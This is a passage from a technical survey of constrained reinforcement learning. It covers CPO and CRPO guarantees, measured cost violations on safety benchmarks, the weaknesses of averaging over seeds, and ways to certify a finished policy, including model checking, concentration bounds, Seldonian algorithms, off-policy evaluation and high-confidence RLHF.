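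Liu and colleagues show that OptPess-LP requires the designer to have a safe policy, but not to know its exact cost. Such a policy is available in many applications. For example, a hospital has its current treatment protocol, and a vehicle can drive slowly. The proofs assume that the policy's expected cost is below the limit, but whether that is true is an empirical question.

All four methods count how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Their error bounds shrink only when the agent returns to the same state many times, which a robot with a camera practically never does. If every image counts as a new state, the count n stays at 0 or 1 and the raised costs never come down, so a pessimistic algorithm would follow the safe policy forever. Bura and colleagues leave function approximation, which includes neural networks, for future work.

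## Neural network policies: bounds and measured violations

A policy that works from camera images has to generalise to states that were not in its training data, so in practice it is a neural network. The same parameters determine the action probabilities in every state, so an update that improves behaviour in one state also changes it in others, including states missing from the data. To keep such a policy within its cost limit during training, an algorithm needs a bound on how much a single update can raise the expected cost.

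### Bounding the cost of the next policy

Achiam and colleagues derive such a bound from the cost advantage. For a policy π, the advantage A_C(s, a) is the extra expected cost of taking action a once in state s and following π afterwards, compared with following π all along. A known identity gives the exact cost of any other policy π′:

J_C(π′) = J_C(π) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ),

where the expectation is over the states that π′ visits and the actions that π′ takes there. But nobody has run π′ yet, so there are no data on the states it visits. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, therefore averages over the states that the current policy π visits. The result is a surrogate for the true cost.

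The robot with two doors shows how the surrogate can underestimate the cost. Opening the second door has a cost of 1, the limit is 0.2, and there is no discounting. Suppose the robot opens each door it reaches with probability 0.2, so its expected cost is 0.04, and an update raises both probabilities to 0.6. For the change at the first door, the surrogate adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, because it uses the old probability of opening the second door. For the change at the second door, it adds another 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, because it uses the old probability of reaching that door. The surrogate cost is 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.2, which meets the limit, but the true cost is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

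The error of 0.16 is the product of the two changes in probability, 0.4 × 0.4. If the update had raised each probability by 0.04 instead, the error would have been 0.0016. Making the update ten times smaller makes the error a hundred times smaller, which is why the surrogate is useful for small updates.

In general, the true cost of π′ exceeds the surrogate by at most

2γε D / (1 − γ)².

D measures how much the policy has changed. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new action probabilities in each state, averaged over the states that π visits. Here ε is the largest average advantage, in absolute value, that the actions of π′ have in any state, not a tolerance.

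If an algorithm adds this term to the surrogate cost and keeps the sum at or below d, the new policy is feasible. The term is 0 when the policy doesn't change, so keeping a feasible policy is always allowed. With a similar penalty on the reward side, the return never falls. If training starts from a feasible policy, this update provably keeps every later policy within the limit, whatever the policy class.

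The drawback is that the penalty is large, at 19,800εD for γ = 0.99. If the current policy's cost is 5 below its limit and ε is 0.1, then D can be at most about 0.0025 even if the surrogate cost doesn't rise at all, which lets the policy change roughly one decision in 400. Achiam and colleagues say that such steps are too small in practice, and CPO does not use this update.

### The update that CPO uses

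CPO drops the penalty and limits the step size directly. It picks the policy with the highest surrogate return among those whose surrogate cost is at most d and whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ. Here δ limits the step size and is not a probability of failure. The policies within δ of the current one form the trust region.

By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, D is at most √(δ/2) inside the trust region. Putting this into the bound gives

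J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the excess can reach about 1,400ε. If costs lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a total above 100, so with a limit of 25 the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.054. To guarantee an excess of at most 1, ε would have to be about 0.0007 or less.

The quantity ε shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one, but it is a maximum over all states, whereas δ limits only an average over the states the robot visits. A network can therefore change drastically in a rare state and still be inside the trust region. The excess doesn't build up from one update to the next, though, because each update starts from the cost of the current policy and uses d as its target again.

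Achiam and colleagues promise "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration" in their abstract, which fits the bound above. But in their comparison with earlier work they claim constraint satisfaction throughout training for arbitrary policy classes, which is true only of the penalised update.

Even the weaker bound assumes that the computer solves the trust-region problem exactly. The code departs from it in several ways:

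1. It replaces the surrogate return and cost by linear functions of the network's parameters, and the KL divergence by a quadratic one.
2. It estimates the current cost, the gradients and the curvature of the KL divergence from a sample of runs.
3. It solves the resulting equations approximately, with the conjugate gradient method, because the curvature matrix is too large to invert.
4. It shortens the proposed step until the sampled surrogate cost meets the limit, without measuring the new policy's true cost.
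5. If the policy is so far over the limit that no permitted step would bring it back, it takes a step that only reduces cost and ignores reward.

To compensate for the errors, Achiam and colleagues raise the cost in each state by a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. This is a form of constraint tightening, but no theorem shows that the added amount is large enough to cover the errors.

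In experiments, CPO mostly kept the cost close to its limit, averaged over 5 or 10 training runs per task. A point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid had to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower zone, and the first two also had to collect apples while avoiding bombs. A primal-dual method with the same trust region often exceeded the limit during training. With the four-legged robot, it roughly met the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost jumped before the multiplier could adjust. Most of these curves show the raised cost, which is never below the true cost. In a separate comparison on the true cost, CPO came close to satisfying the constraint even when trained without the raised cost.

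These results suggest that the worst-case bound is far too pessimistic for such tasks. But they don't replace the bound, because an average over ten runs is weak evidence about the worst run.

### What the policy class leaves out

A network of fixed size cannot represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues call a policy class ε-universal if, for every policy, it contains a stand-in whose action probabilities differ by at most ε in total in each state. (The letter now measures the policy class.)

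If two policies differ by ε at each step, their state distributions differ by at most tε after t steps, because each decision can add at most ε. Including the difference in the current action raises this bound to (t + 1)ε. The discounted average of the bound over all steps is ε/(1 − γ), so the two occupancy measures differ by at most this much.

Suppose a robot walks along a ledge, and every step after a fall has a cost of 1. The ideal policy never steps off. A network that gives stepping off a probability of 0.0005 at every step differs from the ideal policy by 0.001. With γ = 0.99, the occupancy measures differ by about 0.095, just under the bound of 0.1, and the network's expected cost is 4.7. If the cost limit is 3 and every policy in the class has this same probability of stepping off, none of them is feasible, although the ideal policy has a cost of 0.

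For costs between 0 and 1, replacing a policy with its approximation in the class changes expected cost by at most e = ε/(1 − γ)². This leads to a bound on the duality gap, which was zero when every policy was available. The best policy under a limit tightened by e has an approximation in the class that meets the real limit and whose return is at most e lower. Tightening the limit lowers the best return by at most λ_e e, where λ_e is the multiplier of the tightened problem, so the best return in the class is within (1 + λ_e)e of the unrestricted optimum. The optimal dual value for the class lies between these two returns, so the duality gap is also at most (1 + λ_e)e, which is small for a rich network but not zero. If the feasibility margin is smaller than e, there may be no policy that meets the tightened limit, and the bound is then useless.

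Paternain and colleagues print the theorem with 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1/(1 − γ)². This seems to be a slip, since converting an occupancy measure into a return requires another division by 1 − γ. For example, if the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step on the ledge and no limit binds, restricting the policy class lowers the return by 4.7, but the printed formula would allow a drop of only 0.1.

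The experiments in the gridworld with two bridges also tested coarser policy classes, which forced groups of neighbouring squares to share one set of action probabilities. The duality gap grew with the size of the groups, and with the largest groups the agent couldn't learn the task.

Adding neurons doesn't always make ε small. Paternain and colleagues concede that the usual network for continuous actions outputs only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. A constrained optimum may have to mix two very different actions, such as riding fast and riding slowly, but a bell curve can't concentrate on two separate speeds however large the network is.

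### Feasibility with a rich network

A small duality gap is a statement about optimal values, so it doesn't remove the earlier difficulty of recovering a policy. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) proves a stronger result for supervised learning, where a model learns to predict labels from examples. Suppose that every function in some convex set is within a distance ν of a network in the class. Then any network that minimises the Lagrangian at the best multipliers has nearly the same constraint values as the solution over the convex set, which is feasible. The difference is at most a constant times √ν, so reducing the bound tenfold requires a class that approximates a hundred times better. The constant grows with the multipliers, so stricter requirements make the bound worse.

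The proof requires the objective to be strongly convex in the model's outputs, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Each multiplier then has only one ideal minimiser, and a network that nearly minimises the Lagrangian must be close to it. The proof also assumes smooth losses, a strict form of the feasibility margin, and constraints that are independent of one another near the solution.

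In their experiment, neural networks predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, under the constraint that changing a person's recorded race or gender should barely alter the prediction. At least one constraint was violated in 85% of the iterations plotted, so stopping training at an arbitrary iteration would usually have given a model that violated a constraint. But the violations were small. The final network satisfied the constraints about as well as a random mixture of the networks from training, and richer networks reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten.

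This explains why the last iterate can work well in supervised learning, but the explanation doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning. Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so it has no curvature. At the courier's best multiplier, all policies tie, so even a network that can represent every policy may end up always riding fast. An entropy bonus would add some curvature, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

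### Switching between reward and cost

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) uses no multipliers. At each iteration, its algorithm estimates the expected costs of the current policy. If every estimate is at most d + η, where d is the limit and η is a small tolerance, the algorithm adds the policy to a list and takes a step to raise reward. Otherwise it takes a step to lower one of the costs that are too high. It finally returns a policy chosen at random from the list. For a courier with a cost limit of 3 and a tolerance of 0.5, the algorithm would try to raise reward if the estimated cost were 3.4, and to lower the cost if it were 3.6.

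For problems that fit in a table, Xu and colleagues prove that after T iterations both the loss of return and the excess cost are at most of order

√(SA) / ( (1 − γ)^1.5 √T ),

with high probability and from any starting policy. To bring both below a given error, T must grow as one over the error squared. Each iteration also needs about T steps to estimate the costs, so the total number of steps grows as one over the fourth power of the error.

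Every policy on this list passed the check, so if the estimates are accurate, none exceeds the limit by much more than η. This is an advantage over the mixtures from primal-dual training, where individual policies can be far over the limit as long as the average is not. The random draw matters only for the guarantee on return, so an engineer who deploys the latest policy on the list keeps the bound on cost. The last iterate may not satisfy that bound, because it may have failed the check.

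Xu and colleagues extend the result to a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, in which training adjusts only the weights into that layer. The bound then has an extra term of order

1 / ( (1 − γ)^2.5 m^(1/8) ),

which more training doesn't remove. Halving it takes a network 256 times as wide. For γ = 0.99 and ignoring constants, the width would have to be 10²⁴ before this term fell to 100, the largest total that costs between 0 and 1 can reach. The prescribed tolerance η also contains a term proportional to m/√T, so wider networks need more iterations too.

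The theorem assumes that a network of infinite width can represent the expected future cost and reward of every policy, and that the state features aren't concentrated in a few directions. It also assumes that sampling noise rarely takes extreme values, although the proof also works under a weaker assumption, with a worse dependence on the failure probability.

In two simulated balancing and swinging tasks, the algorithm's costs, averaged over 10 training runs, reached their limits faster than a primal-dual method's and stayed almost exactly there. The runs used a trust-region optimiser and networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, while the theorem covers natural policy gradient and a single hidden layer. The experiment therefore supports the idea of switching but can't confirm the bound.

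### Costs that trained agents reach

Ray, Achiam and Amodei set a pattern for measuring constraint violations in 2019 with Safety Gym and their baseline, PPO-Lagrangian. The baseline adds a Lagrange multiplier to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that restrains the size of each update. Much recent work uses a later suite, Safety Gymnasium. *SB-TRPO* (2025) lists the violations counted in the suite's navigation tasks as contact with hazards, pushing hazards around and leaving a safe region. In the velocity tasks, each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the count. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* gives the length of a velocity episode as up to 1,000 steps.

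*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the suite's cost limit as 25, which allows speeding for 2.5% of a full velocity episode. This limit applies to the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode, while the bounds of Achiam and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues apply to discounted sums.

*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares five algorithms on eight of these tasks. FOCOPS is similar to CPO but takes less computation. CPPOPID is a primal-dual method that adjusts its multiplier with a PID controller, a standard tool from control engineering. P3O penalizes any cost above the limit, and FCPO, which the paper introduces, combines such a penalty with a trust region. The table shows mean costs after training, against a limit of 25.

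| Task | CPO | FOCOPS | CPPOPID | P3O | FCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, circle | 15.0 | 84.1 | 46.9 | 1.0 | 13.7 |
| Car, circle | 64.7 | 92.1 | 35.0 | 64.7 | 16.1 |
| Point, goal | 26.5 | 29.3 | 28.6 | 27.9 | 29.8 |
| Car, goal | 30.3 | 30.8 | 24.6 | 15.7 | 31.4 |
| Ant, velocity | 14.3 | 13.9 | 30.0 | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| Half-cheetah, velocity | 21.0 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 27.8 | 5.1 |
| Swimmer, velocity | 26.7 | 25.2 | 23.2 | 42.9 | 19.4 |
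| Humanoid, velocity | 0.2 | 20.4 | 36.5 | 285.8 | 5.9 |

In 21 of the 40 cases, the finished policy is over the limit. (CPO and P3O have identical results in the car circle task, to the second decimal of the reward, so one of them is probably a copying error.) FCPO does best, staying within the limit in six of eight tasks, but it fails both goal tasks. Bad luck in one training run is unlikely to explain this, because Sun and colleagues also report FCPO's final costs for four penalty strengths, and all eight results in the goal tasks are above 25, between 27.3 and 33.5.

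FCPO also has a theorem that a feasible policy stays feasible, and an infeasible policy's excess never grows, if the algorithm solves its penalised problem exactly. As with CPO, following the theory would make the steps too small, so the code uses a trust region and PPO's clipped updates instead. The remaining worst-case bound includes the same excess term as CPO's.

Some methods had even larger violations during training. In the two circle tasks, FOCOPS had spikes in which some episodes had costs over 100. CPPOPID alternated between meeting the limit and exceeding it. Sun and colleagues describe CPO as rarely over the limit after its initial exploration, which is hard to reconcile with its final cost of 64.7 in the car circle task.

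Part of the explanation may be that the evaluation changes the policy. The policy chooses actions randomly during training, but the evaluation switches the randomness off. A courier that rides fast with probability 0.6 has a cost of 6, but if it always takes its more likely action, it rides fast every time and the cost is 10. In the point circle task, switching off the randomness roughly doubled FCPO's reward, from around 47 to 96. Neither a convergence theorem nor the cost measured in training applies to the deterministic version.

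PPO-Lagrangian can come much closer to its target. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tests it on six Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 20 and reports final costs between 18.5 and 20.8. Two of the six are slightly over the limit, as one would expect when the multiplier pushes the cost towards the limit from both sides. Training with a slightly stricter limit would probably have corrected this. In two other tasks, though, the agent met the limit but earned almost no reward.

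Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, found much worse results for the same algorithm in simulated driving. They trained with a limit of 25 and counted how many of the final policies' episodes exceeded it and how many exceeded four times that limit.

| Task | Training runs | Test episodes | Cost above 25 | Cost above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, light traffic | 3 | 150 | 18.0% | 14.0% |
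| MetaDrive, medium traffic | 5 | 250 | 32.8% | 26.0% |
| MetaDrive, dense traffic | 10 | 500 | 39.2% | 31.6% |
| Bullet, car reaching a goal | 6 | 1,200 | 20.8% | 13.2% |

A single episode's cost may exceed 25 without violating a constraint on the expected cost. But in dense traffic, 31.6% of episodes have a cost above 100, so the average must be above 31.6 even if every other episode has zero cost. By the same reasoning, the average in medium traffic is above 26. These policies therefore violate the constraint at the end of training, on scenarios from the pool they trained on.

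Tetteh and Fleming's own method adds a reward bonus from a model that compares camera images with written descriptions of good driving. It reduced the share of episodes above 100 from 31.6% to 19.4% in dense traffic but raised it from 14.0% to 32.7% in light traffic. A second set of training runs of this method, with effectively the same settings, gave shares 7 to 8 percentage points different from the first. In dense traffic, the sets differed by 11.5 points even on the four random seeds both used (the numbers that initialise the random choices in training). A comparison based on a few training runs can therefore easily mislead.

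An agent can also have a low cost because it does very little. In a racing task, Tetteh and Fleming ran 1,000 test episodes, and no car completed any of the track's seven stages. Across groups of policies, average cost rose almost in proportion to the distance driven. In dense traffic, 28.6% of episodes with their method had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian.

### What averages over seeds hide

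Papers usually average costs over training runs with a few random seeds, and this average can differ greatly from the cost of an individual policy. If nine runs end at a cost of 20 and one at 60, the average is 24 and the algorithm appears to meet a limit of 25, although one of the ten policies far exceeds it.

In one group of three runs on the racing task, Tetteh and Fleming's method had an average training cost of 30.5, but only one run was over the limit of 25. The costs of the other two runs make up at most 50 of the total of 91.5, so the third run's cost was at least 41.5. Tetteh and Fleming report the number of runs over the limit next to the average, which makes such a failure visible.

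The comparison by Sun and colleagues has a different weakness. Its training curves average over five runs, but the costs after training come from a single training seed, tested with ten evaluation seeds. The reported standard deviations therefore measure how much the cost varies between tests of one policy, not how often training fails.

In the point circle task, CPO's mean cost of 15.0 counts as feasible, but the standard deviation is 59.2. Costs can't be negative, so a standard deviation that large means at least one test result was above 200, more than eight times the limit.

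More training runs would help, but doing enough of them to be convincing takes a lot of compute. If five independent runs all end with feasible policies, the true failure rate of training could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. After ten successes, it could still be as high as 26%.

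## Certifying a finished policy

Someone who deploys a policy mainly needs to know whether that policy satisfies its constraints. Ten successful training runs are weak evidence about the algorithm, but anyone can compute or test the policy's expected cost J_C(π̂) directly, without trusting the optimiser, the step sizes or the convergence proof.

### Computing the cost in a known model

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, a computer can calculate the cost exactly. For a fixed policy π, let V(s) be the expected discounted cost of a run that starts in state s. Then

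V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ C(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

with one such equation for each state. The equations are linear and, because γ is below 1, have exactly one solution. The average of V over the starting states is J_C(π).

The earlier check of the vehicle's cost on the road solved two equations of this kind. For a trained policy that drives fast with probability 0.5, and so slides into the ditch with probability 0.05 at each step on the road, they are

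V(road) = 0.9 × [ 0.05 V(ditch) + 0.95 V(road) ]

V(ditch) = 1 + 0.9 V(road).

The solution has V(road) ≈ 0.431, which is under the limit of 0.45.

Solving such equations by elimination takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states. Programs for large models use repeated substitution instead. They start with V = 0 everywhere, put the current values into the right-hand side, and take the results as the new values. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The values approach the true cost from below, so a program that stops early underestimates it. If the last round changed no value by more than η, the true values can still be up to γη/(1 − γ) higher, which is 99η for γ = 0.99.

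Looking for an upper bound is safer. Suppose each state is given a number U(s), and substituting these numbers into the right-hand side never gives a result above U(s). Further substitutions can then only lower the values or leave them unchanged, and they converge to V, so U(s) is at least V(s) in every state. For the vehicle, U(road) = 0.44 and U(ditch) = 1.40 pass this check, because the right-hand sides are 0.4392 and 1.396. A calculator is enough to confirm that the cost from the road is at most 0.44, however the two numbers were found.

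Probabilistic model checkers automate such calculations. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user supplies a finite Markov model and a formal statement of the property to check. The property could be a limit on expected cost or on the probability of ever entering the ditch. The program builds the full list of states and transitions, simplifies it, and solves equations like those above. Fixing the policy leaves one choice per state, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain. The policy can be a neural network, since the program only needs its action probabilities in each state.

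A model checker can also find the highest cost that any policy can have. On the road, that cost is 0.826. If the limit were 0.9, every policy would be feasible, and nobody would have to examine the trained one.

The main obstacle to model checking is the number of states. Volk and colleagues model a children's board game in which players pick fruit before a raven arrives. A small version, with two pieces each of two kinds of fruit, has 90 states, and the full game has about 22,500. A robot with ten sensors, each with ten possible readings, would have ten billion. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), the time to check an MDP grows polynomially with the size of the model. It can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula that states the property, but for simple formulas it grows only linearly.

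Model checkers can themselves be wrong. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, list four sources of error: ordinary bugs, algorithms whose unsoundness has gone unnoticed, rounding errors, and faults in third-party software the checker relies on. They propose that the model checker output a certificate that a much simpler program can check. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to prove their certificates sound and to generate a verified program for checking them.

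The certificate for an upper bound on the probability of reaching a bad state is a list of numbers like U, one per state. A lower bound needs additional evidence that the bad state is reachable. For example, if a robot stands still forever, the equation for its probability of reaching a ditch is just x = x, so a claimed probability of 1 satisfies the equation even though the robot never reaches the ditch. A safety claim usually needs the upper bound.

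None of this protects against a wrong model. If the real chance of sliding is 12% per fast step instead of 10%, the expected cost of the policy above is 0.512. The policy then breaks the limit even though every step of the calculation was correct.

### Testing the policy by running it

Someone who can run the policy in the real environment doesn't need a model. Suppose that n independent runs have total costs between 0 and b, with average X̄. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

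J_C(π) ≤ X̄ + b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The tester certifies the policy if the right-hand side is at most d. A courier's total cost lies between 0 and 10, so with 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the added margin is 0.387, and the sample mean must be at most 2.61 to certify a limit of 3. The tester has to stop each run at some point. After 100 rides, the remaining discounted cost is at most 0.0003, which the tester can add to the measured cost.

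A courier that rides fast with probability 0.25 has an expected cost of 2.5 and passes the test almost every time. If the probability is 0.27, the expected cost is 2.7 and the courier almost always fails, even though it satisfies the constraint. Certifying a policy with an expected cost of 2.9 would take roughly 15,000 runs or more. A developer who plans to test a policy should therefore train it against a stricter limit than the test uses, so that its expected cost is low enough to pass.

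Hoeffding's inequality does not use the variance of the costs. For a courier near the limit, the standard deviation of the total cost is only about 1.05, and tests that use it have smaller margins.

| Test | Assumption about the runs | Margin for 1,000 runs | Largest sample mean that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Independent, costs between 0 and 10 | 0.387 | 2.61 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Independent, costs between 0 and 10 | 0.176 | 2.82 |
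| Student's t-test | Independent, with a normally distributed sample mean | 0.055 | 2.94 |

The t-test looks by far the best, and its assumption is nearly true for the courier, but it fails badly when most of the cost comes from rare events. Suppose a policy has a total cost of 10 in one run out of 2,000 and 0 in all others. Its expected cost is 0.005, and the limit is 0.004. There is a 61% chance that 1,000 runs include no costly run. The sample mean and sample standard deviation are then both 0, so the t-test gives an upper bound of 0 and certifies an infeasible policy. The test's actual error probability in this example is therefore at least 61%, instead of the intended 5%.

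In a valid test, δ limits the chance that an infeasible policy passes. It is easily mistaken for a limit on the share of certified policies that are infeasible, but that share depends on the training algorithm. Suppose an algorithm produces 90 infeasible policies and 10 feasible ones, and the feasible ones always pass. If each infeasible policy passes with probability 5%, about 4.5 of them pass, making up 31% of the certified policies. The quality of training therefore still matters, although the test does protect someone who submits a single policy to it.

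The tested policy must also be the deployed one, so the certificate no longer applies if the developer then makes the policy deterministic or gives it one more training update.

### Fresh data and repeated attempts

The test needs fresh runs, because the algorithm picked the policy partly for its low cost in the training runs, and some of that low cost was luck.

The same problem arises if a developer tests several candidates. If 20 infeasible policies each have a 5% chance of passing, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep the overall error below δ, the developer can test each of k candidates at δ/k. The k error probabilities then add up to at most δ, even if all candidates share one data set. For 20 couriers, this raises Hoeffding's margin from 0.387 to 0.547. For 1,000 couriers, the margin is 0.704. Because it grows slowly with k, the developer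 can test many candidates, as long as k includes every one tested.

This correction assumes that the developer chose the candidates before looking at the test data. If the developer studies the failed runs and retrains the policy to avoid them, the new policy depends on those runs and must be tested on fresh ones. A developer who doesn't know how many attempts it will take can use new data each time and test at δ/2, then δ/4, then δ/8, and so on, since these levels also add up to at most δ.

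### Rare disasters

If the cost of a run is 1 when a disaster happens and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability q of a disaster. The chance of seeing no disaster in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is above about 3/n, this chance is below 5%, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. So after n runs without a disaster, we can say with 95% confidence that q is at most about 3/n.

Certifying that the probability of disaster is at most one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without a disaster. If each run is a ten-minute drive, that is 57 years of driving. If one disaster occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so a tester who planned in advance to allow for one needs about 4.7 million runs in total. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 trillion runs.

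A simulator can produce three million runs quickly, but the resulting certificate applies only to the simulator. If the simulated brakes never wear out, more runs won't reveal crashes caused by worn brakes.

### Building the test into the algorithm

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, make such a test part of the learning algorithm. They write a(D) for the solution that algorithm a returns when it trains on data D, and g for a measure of undesirable behaviour that should not exceed 0. In a constrained MDP, g would be J_C(π) − d. The algorithm must satisfy

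Pr[ g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the only randomness is in D. They call an algorithm with this property Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. Their basic design has four steps.

1. Split the data into two parts. In one of their algorithms, 20% goes to choosing a candidate and 80% to testing it.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate with good performance that also seems likely to pass the test. To be careful, the version with a t-test doubles the margin that it expects the test to add.
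3. Compute an upper bound on g for this candidate from the second part.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most 0. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The guarantee comes entirely from the test in steps 3 and 4. Step 2 can use any optimiser, including a neural network with no convergence theorem, because a poor optimiser only makes the algorithm return "No Solution Found" more often.

An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would still be Seldonian, so the guarantee alone doesn't make an algorithm useful. The design assumes that returning no solution is safe, which is reasonable if, for example, a hospital can keep its current treatment policy. Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not be viable where somebody has to make a new decision whatever the data show.

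They distinguish Seldonian algorithms from quasi-Seldonian ones, which rely on reasonable but false assumptions, such as the normal distribution behind the t-test. Quasi-Seldonian algorithms often need far less data. But they warn against calling such an algorithm Seldonian provided its assumption holds, because in real use the assumption will hold only approximately.

In one experiment, algorithms classified students by predicted grades under five definitions of fairness, with 250 trials for each amount of training data. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms kept their failure rates below the promised 5% throughout. Two existing fairness methods each returned unfair classifiers under at least one definition, often when data were scarce. To remain this reliable with little data, the new algorithms often returned no classifier.

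The reinforcement learning experiment in "Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines" adjusts insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A new policy must not make low blood sugar more prevalent than the current policy does. Over 200 trials, a standard algorithm often proposed policies that broke this constraint, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never proposed one that did, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. By the 3/n rule, no failures in 200 trials implies with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1.5%, at least in this simulator.

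### When nobody may run the policy

The diabetes algorithm had to use data from the old policy to estimate how new policies would perform, because trying a bad insulin policy on a patient is dangerous. This is called off-policy evaluation. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, contrast it with statistical model checking, which collects many runs of the policy being checked.

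The standard method is importance weighting. Let π_b be the old policy and π the new one. A run with states s₁, …, s_T and actions a₁, …, a_T gets the weight

w = [ π(a₁ | s₁) / π_b(a₁ | s₁) ] × … × [ π(a_T | s_T) / π_b(a_T | s_T) ].

The weight w is a run's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The transition probabilities appear in both and cancel, so the method needs no model of the environment. Multiplying each old run's total cost by its w and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected cost, provided the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might take.

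Suppose the old courier rides fast with probability 0.1 and the new one with probability 0.3. Each fast ride multiplies the weight by 3, and each slow ride by 7/9. The weight always averages 1, but its spread grows rapidly with the number of rides.

| Rides per run | Largest possible weight | Standard deviation of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 243 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 6.2 |
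| 20 | 3.5 billion | 39.5 |

The variance is 1.44^T − 1, so ten more rides multiply it by about 40, and the data needed for a given accuracy grow at the same rate. Discounting doesn't solve the problem, because even if each ride's cost is weighted only by the ratios up to that ride, its squared contribution still grows by a factor of 0.81 × 1.44 ≈ 1.17 per ride. A small sample usually misses the runs with huge weights, so the cost estimate will typically be too low.

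*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives an example of how loose a lower bound on a policy's return can be. It uses 100,000 runs of an old policy in a simple control task with 20 steps, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, but Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000. Its margin is proportional to the largest possible weighted return, which was over a billion, although the largest observed was about 316. The empirical Bernstein inequality gave a lower bound of −129,703.

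Their own inequality caps every weighted return at a threshold, which worked best at around 100 in this task. Capping never raises the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the original one. The resulting bound was 0.154. They choose the threshold from a twentieth of the data and compute the bound from the rest, so that the threshold is independent of the data behind the bound.

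When this method is applied to a cost limit, cutting off high weighted costs would make the policy look safer than it is. The tester should turn the cost into a utility, such as 1 − (cost/10) for the courier, and bound that utility from below. This also protects against actions that the old policy never takes. If the old courier never rides fast, every weighted cost is 0, so the estimated cost of any new policy is also 0. But for a new courier that rides fast with probability 0.3, the weights over 20 rides are all 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008, so the estimated utility is close to 0 and no test would certify the policy.

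In a second experiment, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh tested whether the method could show that a new policy for choosing web advertisements would get more clicks than the old one. They used a simulator trained on data from a large company's website, with 20 steps per visitor. Their bound confirmed the improvement with 95% confidence after two million runs. Needing that many runs may be acceptable for a website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but not for a hospital.

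Policies close to the old one need much less data. If the new courier rides fast with probability 0.12 instead of 0.3, the standard deviation of the weight over 20 rides is about 0.3. A developer can therefore change the policy in small steps and certify each new version before collecting data with it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh) uses off-policy tests to do this, so that each policy has at most a chance δ of performing below a level the user sets.

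The diabetes algorithm avoids the long product by drawing a policy at random from a known distribution at the start of each run and following it throughout. The weight is then a single ratio of the probability of drawing that policy under the new distribution to its probability under the old one, however long the run is. But the certificate covers only the new distribution as a whole. Like the mixture policies from primal-dual training, that distribution may contain individual policies that break the limit.

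The algorithm compares a small number l of candidate distributions on the same data. It also has to estimate the current policy's performance, so it splits δ into l + 1 parts.

### High-confidence fine-tuning of language models

Running a language model on test prompts takes little compute and, in a closed experiment, harms nobody, so developers can test the model directly and don't need importance weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian design to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF, which trains separate reward and cost models from people's judgements of which answers are more helpful and which are more harmful. Safe RLHF then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a threshold τ, normally 0, but it doesn't test whether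 the finished model meets that threshold.

HC-RLHF sets some prompts aside for a test. On the remaining prompts it trains the model with a Lagrange multiplier under the stricter constraint

average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ τ.

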